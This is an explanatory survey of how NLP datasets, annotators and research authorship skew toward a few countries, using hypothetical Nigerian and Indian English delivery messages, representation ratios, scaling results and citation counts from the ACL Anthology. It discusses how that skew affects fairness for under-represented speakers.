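# Geographic and demographic skew in NLP datasets and research authorship, and its consequences for fairness

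## What is skewed, and compared with what

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and building of computer systems that handle human language, such as search engines, translators, spam filters and chatbots. These systems learn from text that people wrote and from people's judgments about text. A few countries and social groups supply far more than their share of the text, the judgments and the NLP researchers. Researchers who study this geographic and demographic skew measure its size and examine whether everyone else gets worse results.

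Suppose a delivery company buys a system that reads customers' messages in English and works out what each customer wants. The company tests it on several thousand messages, nearly all by Americans and Britons, and the system gets 95 percent right. But the company also has customers in Nigeria and India. One in Lagos writes that she is stuck in a "go-slow" (a traffic jam) and would like her parcel "next tomorrow" (the day after tomorrow). *Nigerian English* (Ugwuanyi and Aboh, 2025) lists both expressions as normal usage among educated Nigerians. A customer in Mumbai asks the company to "prepone" a delivery, which in Indian English means to bring it forward.

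A current system may well know all three expressions, but the company can't find out from its test. If the system got only 75 percent of the Nigerian and Indian messages right, and those customers sent half of all messages, the true success rate would be 85 percent and the test score would still be 95. Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021) give a similar example in *Dataset Geography*. They argue that an English dataset that mentions only British people and places probably does not represent speakers of Nigerian or Jamaican English, and that an evaluation can be trusted only if its data are representative.

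### Where people enter the making of a system

Before any text exists, somebody decides what the system is for. In the delivery case, somebody listed the things a customer might want, and the system has no category for a request that isn't on the list.

Developers then collect text. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict words from a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Its contents depend on the people whose writing is available in digital form and on the engineers who choose the sources and decide what to filter out.

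Labels can also be skewed. Developers pay or recruit annotators to mark each text with the answer that the system should learn to give. Suppose the company asks a Nigerian customer, "Hasn't the parcel come?", and she answers "Yes". Ugwuanyi and Aboh explain that in Nigerian English this can mean "Yes, it has not come", but an annotator in Ohio would probably mark the parcel as delivered.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the text and the labels, so the system learns the Ohio reading. Chatbots are then trained further on post-training data, such as sample instructions, conversations and people's preferences between answers. The tastes of the people who supply these data also determine what counts as a good answer.

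Finally, developers test the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. If annotators from the same pool wrote those answers, the benchmark counts the misread "yes" as correct, so the mistake does not lower the score.

Researchers have studied some of these steps much more than others. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in NLP. Nearly all looked for the source of bias in the system's predictions, and many also looked in the dataset. Only a few examined how researchers had defined the task, instructed the annotators or chosen the measure of success. Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language*, likewise argue that dialect matters at several stages, so adding a new dataset is not enough.

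### Authors, represented people and annotators

At least three things can be skewed: who writes the research, whom the data represent and who labels the data. They can vary independently, but they are easy to confuse because the same few countries long seemed to dominate all three. For example, a team at a university in Beijing can build an English benchmark from American newspaper articles and pay people in Nairobi to label it. China is then the producer country (where the makers work), the United States is the represented country (whose people, sources or events the data contain), and the labels record Kenyan judgments. This dataset would be counted as Chinese if classified by where its authors work, but as American if classified by the places it mentions.

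A dataset can represent a country through its authorship, its variety of language or its subject. A Lagos newspaper's report on a US election is Nigerian in its authorship and its English, but American in its subject. A system trained on many such reports might handle Nigerian grammar well and still have little information about Nigerian towns. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of NLP datasets by country, treats the language label "English" as weak evidence of the country represented, because people use English all over the world.

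Showing who gets worse service requires separate evidence. A team's nationality doesn't determine where its data comes from, since an all-American team could gather Nigerian messages with great care, and a Nigerian team could train on American text because it was free.

### Languages and varieties of one language

Much of the writing on inequality in NLP compares languages. The world has almost 7,000 of them, and most have little digital text for models to learn from. A Yoruba speaker faces this problem when a tool doesn't support Yoruba. A customer in Lagos who writes in English faces a different problem, since the tool does support English.

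Linguists call Nigerian English a variety of English, meaning a systematic form of the language that belongs to a nation or community. Ugwuanyi and Aboh distinguish its features, such as "furnitures", from learners' mistakes because most Nigerians use them and accept them in official settings. Some varieties belong to a community within one country, as African American English does, so geographic and demographic skew can overlap. Joshi and colleagues use "dialect" for national varieties, regional dialects and the speech of particular social groups, and they acknowledge that the boundary between a dialect and a language is a fine one. Creoles, languages that grew out of the mixing of others, are close to that boundary. Counting Nigerian Pidgin as English can change the total number of English speakers in Nigeria by tens of millions.

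English is the main case here because when a system handles one person's English better than another's, there are fewer possible explanations than when it handles one language better than another. English and Yoruba, for example, differ in grammar, spelling and quantity of text, any of which could cause a system to handle Yoruba worse.

### The representation ratio

To say that a country is over-represented is to compare its share with some other share. The representation ratio makes the comparison explicit:

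representation ratio = (group's share of the data or authors) ÷ (group's share of a baseline population)

A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, 3 means three times the proportional share, and 0.5 means half of it. People can reasonably disagree about which baseline to use, and the choice can reverse the conclusion.

An imaginary dataset contains 1,000 English messages: 600 American, 150 British, 50 Indian, 20 Nigerian and 180 from elsewhere. The table gives each country's ratio against three baselines, with its share of each baseline in brackets.

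| Country | Share of dataset | World population | All English speakers | First-language English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 15 (4%) | 3 (20%) | 0.9 (66%) |
| United Kingdom | 15% | 19 (0.8%) | 3.5 (4.3%) | 0.9 (16%) |
| India | 5% | 0.3 (18%) | 0.6 (9%) | about 70 (0.07%) |
| Nigeria | 2% | 0.7 (3%) | 0.25 (8%) | about 2 (1%) |

The speaker totals behind these shares vary in age and quality. Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, put the number of English speakers in 2026 at about 1.49 billion, including 372 million first-language speakers. The US Census Bureau's survey for 2022 gives 299 million speakers in the United States, and the 2021 census gives 64 million in Britain. For India, Imminent's *Economy + Geopolitics* reproduces the 2011 census figure of 129 million speakers, of whom about 260,000 had English as a first language. The number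 in Nigeria is unknown. Ugwuanyi and Aboh start from a 2010 estimate that 53 percent of Nigerians speak English, which comes to about 117 million in a population of 220 million, and they think the real figure may be higher. They also cite a 2009 estimate of just over 4 million first-language speakers.

The imaginary dataset heavily over-represents America and Britain when compared with all English speakers. Compared with first-language speakers only, it slightly under-represents both countries and appears to greatly over-represent India. The result for India casts doubt on the first-language baseline. Open's *The India We Miss* reports from the same census that more than 99 percent of India's English users had it as a second or third language, so this baseline leaves out nearly all of them. It might suit a study of how children acquire English, but not a product that Indians use in English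 at work.

Internet users are another common baseline, on the reasoning that a system trained on web text can only reflect people who are online. Imminent puts Nigeria's internet users at 109 million, or 45.5 percent of the population. That is a little under 2 percent of the roughly 6 billion people online worldwide, which gives Nigeria a ratio of about 1.1. Depending on the baseline, then, the same 20 messages give Nigeria a quarter of its proper share, slightly more than its share, or double. The internet baseline helps explain how a skew arose, but it is a weak standard of fairness because it leaves out people whom poor access already keeps offline.

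The number of English speakers depends on how much skill is required to count as one, as Crystal (2008) shows in *Two thousand million?*. An older estimate for South Asia, limited to people who could use English more or less effectively, was 3 percent of the population. When Crystal asked linguists in India in 2005, most of them thought that about a third of Indians, or around 350 million people, could hold a domestic conversation in English. If the world total stays fixed, 350 million speakers would put India's ratio in the imaginary dataset at about 0.2. The 3 percent standard, which Crystal regards as out of date, would put it at nearly 2. Joshi and colleagues write that countries such as India have more English speakers than the United States, Australia and England. For India alone, this is true using Crystal's figure but not the census figure, which is less than half the American total.

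National totals also don't show who the speakers are. Newslaundry (2023), an Indian news site, cites a survey in which 41 percent of rich Indians could speak English, compared with fewer than 2 percent of poor Indians. A dataset could reach a perfect ratio for India using only messages from wealthy districts of Delhi.

Researchers use different baselines. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, compare collections of online text with population figures and language censuses. Faisal and colleagues compare the countries that a dataset mentions with the countries where speakers of its language live. They decline to reduce the result to one score because the right measure depends on the dataset's intended use. That seems correct, and it means a ratio without a stated baseline is close to meaningless. Even a ratio of 1 can mislead when the group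 is small. Jamaica has about 2.6 million English speakers, so its proportional share of 1,000 messages is two, which is too few to judge how well a system serves Jamaicans.

### From skew to harm

In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) describe one way a skewed dataset can harm people, which they call exclusion. People always write from some place, time and social position, so every dataset reflects the backgrounds of the people who wrote it. Standard training methods rely on the assumption that all other language will resemble the training sample. When new users write differently, the system performs worse or fails outright. Hovy and Spruit compare this with psychology, where researchers drew most of their subjects from rich Western democracies and treated the results as facts about human nature.

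This position paper cites two studies that found lower accuracy for young people and ethnic minorities, but otherwise relies on argument. It describes exclusion as fairly easy to treat, sometimes by discarding part of the over-represented group's text. It presents researchers' choice of topics as harder to fix. Because good tools for English already exist, new ideas are easiest to try in English, which leads to more English tools. The paper also warns that if researchers keep reporting that a group's language is hard to process, people may come to see the group itself as abnormal, a risk that also applies to studies of bias.

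Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, following earlier work by Barocas, Crawford and others. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that it exists. The delivery company's system causes allocational harm if it closes Nigerian complaints unanswered. It causes representational harm if it marks "furnitures" as bad English and rates the writer as uneducated, even if the parcel arrives on time. Gaps in accuracy alone don't fit neatly into either category. Blodgett and colleagues classify them as representational, but a broader usage treats worse service as allocational, because service is itself something a company distributes. The broader usage suits the delivery example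 better.

Blodgett and colleagues' main complaint about the 146 papers was that most used the word "bias" without saying what was wrong. In about a third, the only apparent concern was performance, not ethics. About a fifth gave allocational harm as a motive, yet only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce such harm. Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why.

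A gap in accuracy is often worth closing even without a theory of injustice, but a claim that doesn't specify the harm leaves open what to measure. If a filter scores posts in African American English as more offensive than other posts, readers may come to think worse of the dialect, the platform may delete more of its speakers' posts, or the speakers may start changing how they write to get past the filter. A researcher would need a survey of attitudes for the first, deletion records for the second and interviews for the third, and a fix for one might do nothing for the others. In the delivery case, "the data under-represent Nigeria" becomes the checkable claim that customers in Lagos lose refunds that customers in Leeds receive, because the system reads the Lagos customers' "yes" as proof of delivery.

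## Why under-represented speakers can get worse results: the theory

The delivery company's system can serve Nigerian customers worse than Americans even if nobody intends it, because of the way training works. For each example, the training software calculates a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and it adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the examples. If 95 percent of the training messages are American and 5 percent are Nigerian, then

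average loss = 0.95 × American loss + 0.05 × Nigerian loss

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be the percentage of messages the system gets wrong. Suppose a small model has room for only one of two improvements. The first lowers the American error rate by 1 percentage point and the average by 0.95 points. The second lowers the Nigerian error rate by 15 points and the average by 0.75. Training therefore favours the first. It would favour a Nigerian improvement only if that improvement were more than 19 times as large as the American one.

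The conflict is sharpest when the groups need opposite answers. If a customer answers "Yes" to "Hasn't the parcel come?" and the system has no other information about the sender, it must choose one reading. If all customers follow their own variety of English, the American reading is wrong for 5 percent of these replies and the Nigerian reading for 95 percent. The system therefore minimizes its average error by choosing the American reading, which gets every Nigerian "yes" wrong. More messages in the same proportions wouldn't help, but the delivery address would, because the system could then learn both readings.

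The weights in this average are shares of the training data, which may differ from shares of the customers. If Nigerians send half of all messages but supply 5 percent of the training data, a developer can reweight the data by giving each Nigerian example a weight of 10 and each American one a weight of about 0.5. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (*Representation Matters*, 2021) point out that such large weights make the result unstable because they give a few odd messages a lot of influence. In their experiments, reweighting helped most when a group's share was tiny, and it helped less than a better mix of data would have.

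The problem can also get worse over time. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show that if badly served users leave, training to minimise average loss can make even an initially fair model unfair. If the Nigerian share of new training data dropped from 5 to 3 percent, an improvement for Nigerian speakers would have to be 32 times as large as one for American speakers to reduce the average loss equally. Their alternative minimises the worst loss that any sufficiently large group could suffer, without knowing who belongs to which group. It raised minority users' satisfaction in a test of text autocomplete.

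### How much more data helps

Often the groups' needs don't conflict and the model has simply seen too few examples from one of them. For this situation Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for the error of a group g:

error of g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

- n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together.
- σ_g (sigma) sets how much of the error depends on the group's own examples.
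- τ_g (tau) sets how much depends on the total, whoever supplied it.
- p and q set how fast the two terms shrink as examples accumulate. At 0.5, four times the examples halve a term.
- δ_g (delta) is the floor, the error that remains however much data the developer adds.

Both hypothetical cases below use 10,000 training messages, 500 of them Nigerian, with p and q at 0.5 and a floor of 5 percent. In both, the system initially gets 20 percent of Nigerian messages wrong. The two varieties of English share most of the patterns that matter for the task in the first case (σ² = 0.22, τ² = 14) and few of them in the second (σ² = 3.13, τ² = 1). Each cell is the sum of the own-data term, the total-data term and the floor.

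| Training messages | Most patterns shared | Few patterns shared |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 American, 500 Nigerian | 1 + 14 + 5 = 20% | 14 + 1 + 5 = 20% |
| 9,500 American, 1,000 Nigerian | 0.7 + 13.7 + 5 = 19.4% | 9.9 + 1.0 + 5 = 15.9% |
| 19,000 American, 500 Nigerian | 1 + 10.0 + 5 = 16.0% | 14 + 0.7 + 5 = 19.7% |

Doubling the Nigerian data removes 4.1 points of error when the groups share few patterns and only 0.6 when they share most. In the second case, Nigerian customers gain more from 9,500 extra American messages than from 500 extra Nigerian ones. But 500 extra American messages would remove only 0.3 points, so the Nigerian data still help more per message.

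Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found examples close to both cases. In one, a model sorted photos of animals and vehicles by whether the subject travels by air or land. The fitted τ was almost zero, so pictures of cars and planes hardly helped with horses and birds. In another, a model predicted the star ratings of history and fantasy books from their reviews. If a developer with 2,500 reviews of each genre adds 2,500 more history reviews, the fitted formula predicts that the typical error on history books will fall from 0.69 to 0.65 of a star. About 98 percent of that gain comes through the total-data term, so adding fantasy reviews instead would help nearly as much. None of the five datasets compares varieties of a language. Since Nigerian and American English share most of their grammar and vocabulary, many tasks probably resemble the book reviews more than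 the photos.

Suppose 5 percent of customers are Nigerian, σ is the same for both groups and p is 0.5. The formula then implies that even a developer who cares only about the average customer should over-sample the minority. For a training set of fixed size, average error is lowest when about 12 percent of the examples are Nigerian, a representation ratio of roughly 2.5 against the customer base. Extra examples bring diminishing returns, so the 501st Nigerian message reduces average error more than the 9,501st American one.

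The exact percentage is unreliable. When Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 reviews to estimate the best mix for a dataset eight times as large, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 percent across ten trials. The formula also assumes that data from other groups never makes a group's results worse. But in a collection of skin images from several studies, leaving out the largest study raised the score on the others from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. American examples of "yes" could similarly worsen results for Nigerian customers.

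### When a small share does little harm

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group. They further trained existing models on eleven data mixtures of equal size, with the group's share ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The tasks included spotting toxic comments and diagnosing disease from X-rays. For some groups, accuracy was the same with every mixture, while for one it fell by almost 10 percent when the training data left that group out. Groups that had been rare in the original training data, or that the original model performed poorly on, did not reliably gain from a larger share.

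The benefit depended instead on how differently the model represented the groups internally. A model converts each input into a list of numbers before it answers. If Nigerian and American complaints about late parcels produce nearly the same numbers, whatever the model learned from the American ones also works for the Nigerian ones, which researchers call transfer. Alloula and colleagues measure the separation between groups on a scale from 0 to 1, comparing only examples with the same correct answer. They prove that, for a fixed internal representation, changing the mixture can change a group's accuracy by at most the change in overall accuracy plus twice the separation. If overall accuracy changes by 1 point and the separation is 0.02, a group's accuracy can change by at most 5 points.

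Most of this evidence comes from medical images and yes-or-no tasks, with groups as coarse as white and non-white. The paper warns that people could misuse the result as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

A larger model can help too, because it has room for rare patterns as well as common ones. But Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that when the data contained a misleading shortcut, larger models could make more errors on minority groups even as their average performance improved. Suppose Americans who open with "Good morning" nearly always want an invoice, while Nigerians open that way whatever their request. A large model can learn the shortcut and memorise the few Nigerian exceptions. It then gets every training example right but gives wrong answers to new Nigerian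 customers who want something else. In two image datasets, discarding some of the majority's examples worked better than giving more weight to the minority's examples.

### When equal shares still leave a gap

Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal accuracy. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts. Variance is error from training on a limited sample, and more data reduces it. Bias is error from a model that is too simple or otherwise unsuited to the group. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information it has. If some customers in Lagos answer negative questions the American way and others don't, a bare "yes" from Lagos is noisy in this sense. When noise differs between two groups, no model can give them equal error unless it gets more information, such as the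 courier's tracking record, or performs worse than it could for one of them. An accuracy gap therefore doesn't prove that one group had too little data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the same point about the best possible predictors.

Some groups' examples are also harder to learn from. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) describes toxicity detectors trained for different communities on data that was always half safe and half unsafe. Adding more data improved detection for one community but barely changed it for another. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) finds gaps between groups that persist when researchers change each group's share of the data, and offers the same explanation, that the task is harder to learn for one group.

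Wrong labels can hide a gap, as with the misread "yes", or create one. Suppose American annotators mislabel 2 percent of American messages and 12 percent of Nigerian ones, in both the training and test data. A system that understood every message perfectly would score 98 percent on the American messages and 88 percent on the Nigerian ones, while a system that copied the annotators' mistakes would score 100 percent on both.

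Developers also use tests to choose between models, so a test with few minority examples gives those examples little weight, just as the average loss does. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined how the makers of ten families of speech recognisers had evaluated them in English, and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations took any account of accent diversity. A new version that handled Nigerian speakers worse than the last could easily have passed the other evaluations.

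### Whether scale closes the gap

Rolf and colleagues' formula gives the best theoretical reason to expect scale to help. In the example with few shared patterns, suppose Americans had the same σ, τ and floor as Nigerians. With 10,000 messages, the error would be 9.2 percent for Americans and 20 percent for Nigerians. With a million messages in the same 95 to 5 split, the errors would be 5.4 and 6.5 percent, so the gap would shrink from 10.8 points to 1.1. But if the Nigerian floor were 10 percent, the gap would never fall below 5 points. The gap would also close more slowly if the error for Nigerians fell more slowly.

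Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured such rates. They divide a group's error by the error on a baseline, here US English, and model the ratio as

relative error = γ × F^(Δβ)

where F is the amount of computation used in training, γ sets the starting disparity and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the group's. A positive Δβ means that the relative gap widens even though both errors fall. If US error drops from 1.00 to 0.80 while Nigerian error drops from 1.05 to 0.845, the absolute gap has narrowed slightly but the relative gap has grown from 5 to 5.6 percent.

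Researchers trained 255 language models of different sizes on three collections of text and tested how well each predicted comparable samples of written English from different countries. More computation improved predictions for every country. With each tenfold increase, the relative gap with US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore, and widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria and 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lanka. Across ten countries, the gap tended to narrow more, or widen less, where more English speakers were online when the samples were collected (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). The number of English speakers online is only a stand-in for each country's share of the training text.

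These shifts came from making the models larger. Giving a small model more text barely changed the countries' relative positions. All 255 models used far less computation than a current chatbot, and a small difference in predicting text may not matter to a user. The study is still good evidence against assuming that gaps always close by themselves.

Other recent results are mixed. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that larger models recognise dialects better, up to a plateau, but that even the largest lean towards well-documented ones. Metzger and colleagues compared 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the accent gap had narrowed significantly on only two of eight datasets. *Ticket-Bench* (2025) tested agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that differences between languages shrank with model size in some model families and grew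 in others.

The most recent evidence comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a set of exam questions in 91 languages. Among models with published weights, larger ones were more accurate, but there was no reliable sign that the gap between English and other languages narrowed with size. The four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on region-specific questions in the original language than in English translation, although flaws in the machine translations may explain some of the difference. So the strongest systems no longer show a general advantage for English on this test.

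The models lack local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues identified regional questions on which models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest proportions of such questions. This fits the distinction between shared and unshared patterns, because a model can learn most of the grammar of a Nigerian sentence from American text, but not the name of a Nigerian town's market.

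Diaz and Madaio (2023) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that larger test sets include more groups, and that those groups may disagree about what a good answer is. A rising average score can then hide that the measure suits only some of them.

### Counting speakers or counting groups

Whether one system is better than another can depend on how the groups are weighted in the average. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, make this choice explicit. For each language l, they define utility u_l as the system's performance divided by the best possible performance, or by the best result in any language if the maximum is unknown. They define demand d_l, the weight that each language gets, and add up the results:

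d_l = n_l^τ ÷ (sum of n^τ over all languages)

M_τ = sum of d_l × u_l over all languages

Here n_l is the number of speakers of language l, and τ is an adjustable parameter unrelated to the τ_g in Rolf and colleagues' formula. Setting τ = 1 gives every speaker equal weight, while τ = 0 gives every language equal weight. M_τ ranges from 0 (nobody benefits) to 1 (every language has perfect technology).

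The same calculation works for varieties of English. The table compares two imaginary systems for 300 million American, 117 million Nigerian and 3 million Jamaican speakers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for Americans | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Utility for Nigerians | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Utility for Jamaicans | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| M with speakers equal (τ = 1) | **0.89** | 0.86 |
| M halfway (τ = 0.5) | **0.851** | 0.846 |
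| M with varieties equal (τ = 0) | 0.73 | **0.83** |

System A scores higher if every speaker counts equally, because Americans make up 71 percent of the total. System B scores higher if every variety counts equally, because Jamaicans then carry a third of the weight. System B, whose lowest utility is 0.80, would also rank higher under the worst-case standard of Hashimoto and colleagues. Neither weighting is neutral, since the first lets a company neglect Jamaicans with almost no drop in its score and the second gives one Jamaican the weight of 100 Americans.

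Blasi and colleagues found that weighting languages by their number of speakers makes Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish the priorities for further work. An intermediate weighting favours populous but poorly served languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, and weighting languages more equally favours small ones such as North Sami. They acknowledge that equal utility scores may not mean equal benefits for different users. A single score for a language can also hide differences among its speakers. In question answering, utility was about 10 percent lower for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya.

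Researchers' actual priorities followed neither weighting. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of NLP papers on that language better than the number of speakers did.

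## Who writes and who is cited: counts of NLP authors

Blasi and colleagues counted papers by the language they study. Counting papers by the country where their authors work takes more effort. Most researchers who try it use the ACL Anthology, the open archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which is the field's main society and runs an annual conference also called ACL. The Anthology lists each paper's title, authors, year and venue, but not the authors' locations.

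Several early studies therefore counted languages instead. Robert Munro did so for the 2015 ACL conference. Mohammad (2019), in *The State of NLP Literature*, treated the amount of research on each language as a loose indicator of geographic diversity. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) covers eleven conferences, journals and workshop series, and measures how evenly the papers at each one spread across languages. The measure is entropy:

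entropy = −(sum of p_l × log p_l over all languages)

Here p_l is language l's share of all language mentions in the venue's papers. A venue whose papers mention only English scores 0. With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two languages scores 1 and an even split among eight scores 3.

The language a paper studies is a poor guide to where the paper was written, since work on English can come from anywhere. Andrew Caines examined the geography of NLP conferences directly in 2019, and a 2022 study covered the whole Anthology.

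### From a first page to a country

In *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) started from the 71,568 papers in the Anthology in January 2022. Their software extracted the header of each PDF and searched it for a country name. If it found none, it compared the author's institution with a list of about 18,000 universities. It assigned one country to 48,815 papers, several countries to 7,062 and none to 14,818, about a fifth of the total.

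The researchers then labelled 1,000 randomly chosen papers by hand. The software's answer matched theirs exactly for 845, and in most other cases it had missed one country or found none. Presumably the researchers couldn't find a country on some papers either, and these counted as matches. That would explain why the software was wrong about only 155 papers. It found no country for a fifth of all papers, which would be about 210 of the 1,000.

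Rungta and colleagues argue that the errors don't favour any country, because they come from the formatting of papers, which depends on the venue. But the errors could still be uneven, because authors in different countries may favour different venues. A list of universities can't be used to place a company laboratory that leaves its country out of the header, and "Georgia" in a header could mean the country or the American state.

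Even if every author's location is known correctly, the ranking of countries depends on whether one counts papers, authors or first authors. Suppose a conference has only two papers. The first has five authors, four in China, including the first author, and one in the United States. The second has a single author, in the United States. If each paper counts once for every country where it has an author, the United States leads by two to one. If each author counts once, China leads by four to two. If only first authors count, the two countries tie. Rungta and colleagues count papers, while conference figures are often counts of authors, so the two aren't directly comparable.

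The Anthology also leaves out part of the field, including NLP papers at general machine learning conferences and at local venues that publish in languages other than English. In *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026), a survey of NLP for Tibetan languages, first authors in China wrote 122 of the 140 papers, or 87 percent. But 97 of those 122 appeared outside the Anthology, compared with only 6 of the 18 papers from other countries. Counting only Anthology papers would lower China's share to 25 of 37, or 68 percent. Tibetan is an unusual case, but other topics with a large Chinese-language literature probably have the same problem.

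With those limits, Rungta and colleagues report that authors in North America and Western Europe published 65 percent of the papers, while authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together published 3.7 percent. The latter three regions have about a third of the world's people, so their combined representation ratio is about 0.1. They also have many of the languages that NLP has neglected. By the study's figures, Indonesia has 710 languages, Nigeria 524 and Brazil 228.

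### Which countries' papers get cited

Rungta and colleagues also counted citations from one Anthology paper to another. For each country and year, they divided all the citations its papers had received so far by the number of papers. Among the ten countries that publish the most, the gap between the highest and lowest averages grew from 6.31 citations per paper in 2000 to 15.11 in 2021. The United States had by far the highest average, and Britain and Canada were also well ahead of the rest.

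Median citation counts differ much less between countries than averages do. In 2021 the median American paper had 6 citations and the median Indian paper had 3. A small number of very famous papers raise the American, British and Canadian averages, and these papers keep gaining citations. The gap between the most and least cited of the ten countries is about 3.5 citations per paper one or two years after publication and about 23 after 15 years.

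Another of the study's measures seems to point the other way. For each country k, the researchers calculated how its references were spread over other countries:

F(k, j) = references in k's papers to papers from country j ÷ all references in k's papers

They measured the spread with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality often applied to incomes. It is 0 if a country's references go equally to all ten countries and approaches 1 as they concentrate on a few. The average coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021, so references became more evenly spread.

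Both trends can hold at once because the first is a gap in citations per paper and the second depends on each country's share of all citations. Suppose countries A and B have 100 papers each, averaging 7 citations in A and 1 in B. Twenty years later, the averages are 20 and 5. The gap has grown from 6 to 15, but A's share of all citations has fallen from 88 to 80 percent, and the Gini coefficient has fallen from 0.38 to 0.30. B could also raise its share by publishing more papers, even if each still got few citations.

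The Gini result is therefore weak evidence of growing fairness. Rungta and colleagues calculate that the coefficient would reach zero in about 39 years at the current rate. But at zero, Spanish papers would receive as many citations in total as American papers. Because American authors publish far more papers, equal treatment of individual papers would not produce that result.

### Comparing papers of the same kind

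Citation counts might differ between countries because authors in some countries publish at less prominent venues or work on less popular topics. To test the first explanation, Rungta and colleagues compared papers within each of 13 venues. The median American paper had more citations than the venue's overall median in all 13, and the median British paper did in 10. The median Chinese and Indian papers had fewer in all 13, and the median Japanese paper had fewer in 12.

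To test the second possibility, they grouped papers by common two-word phrases in their titles. American papers were above the median in all ten groups, while Chinese, Indian and Japanese papers were below it in most. The table shows three groups in which the two largest producers have similar numbers of papers.

| Phrase in title | American papers | Median citations | Chinese papers | Median citations |
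|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 82 | 7 | 65 | 4 |
| Dependency parsing | 96 | 10.5 | 68 | 7.5 |
| Relation extraction | 100 | 10 | 81 | 6 |

Neither venue nor topic alone explains the gap, but these comparisons don't hold the year of publication fixed. Chinese output grew late, so the Chinese papers at a given venue are probably newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. Age could account for some of the difference in the table, but not all of it, since the averages differ even between papers of the same age.

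Rungta and colleagues make no claim about causes. Earlier research on citations suggests many, including the quality of the work, the prestige of the institution, national research funding and authors' habit of citing their neighbours. NLP shows this last pattern, as a country's papers generally cite work from that country more than work from any other, so a country with many authors has a large domestic audience. But authors elsewhere also cite American work heavily. The United States receives about 18 percent of the references in the ten countries' papers.

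Collaboration may matter too, because people tend to know and cite their co-authors' work. Rungta and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for how unevenly each region's authors collaborate with the other regions. Between 2000 and 2021, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Africa and from 0.41 to 0.61 for South America. This rise only means that joint papers became concentrated on fewer partners. The researchers describe it as decreased collaboration, but the number of joint papers could have grown.

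Differences in money for computing hardware are unlikely to explain most of the citation gap. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at three leading NLP conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. They recorded the number and type of GPUs, the chips that researchers use to train models. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with enough detail, the fifth with the most computing capacity had 84 to 90 percent of the total capacity but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. A tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Adding capacity to the statistical model explained only 0.4 percentage points more of the variation in rank. However, the study doesn't test differences between countries, and only 38.5 percent of the papers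 reported both the type and the number of GPUs.

All these counts leave out rejected papers. If reviewers held authors in one country to a higher standard, that country's published papers might look unusually good. Outside NLP, Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) describes a study of submissions to elite journals, in which scholars who worked in China or had Chinese-sounding names struggled to get their papers accepted. Rungta and colleagues suggest that future researchers examine NLP rejection rates by location if the records become available.

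### Company authors in the United States and China

Within countries, some employers also have much more influence than others. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, found that the share of Anthology papers with at least one author from a large technology company rose from 5 percent in 2017 to 14 percent in 2022, and that Microsoft had the most such papers.

The researchers searched for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange's list, which leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and some large non-American ones. Their location-finding software also seems unreliable, since it put 5 percent of company affiliations in Mexico, more than in India or Britain.

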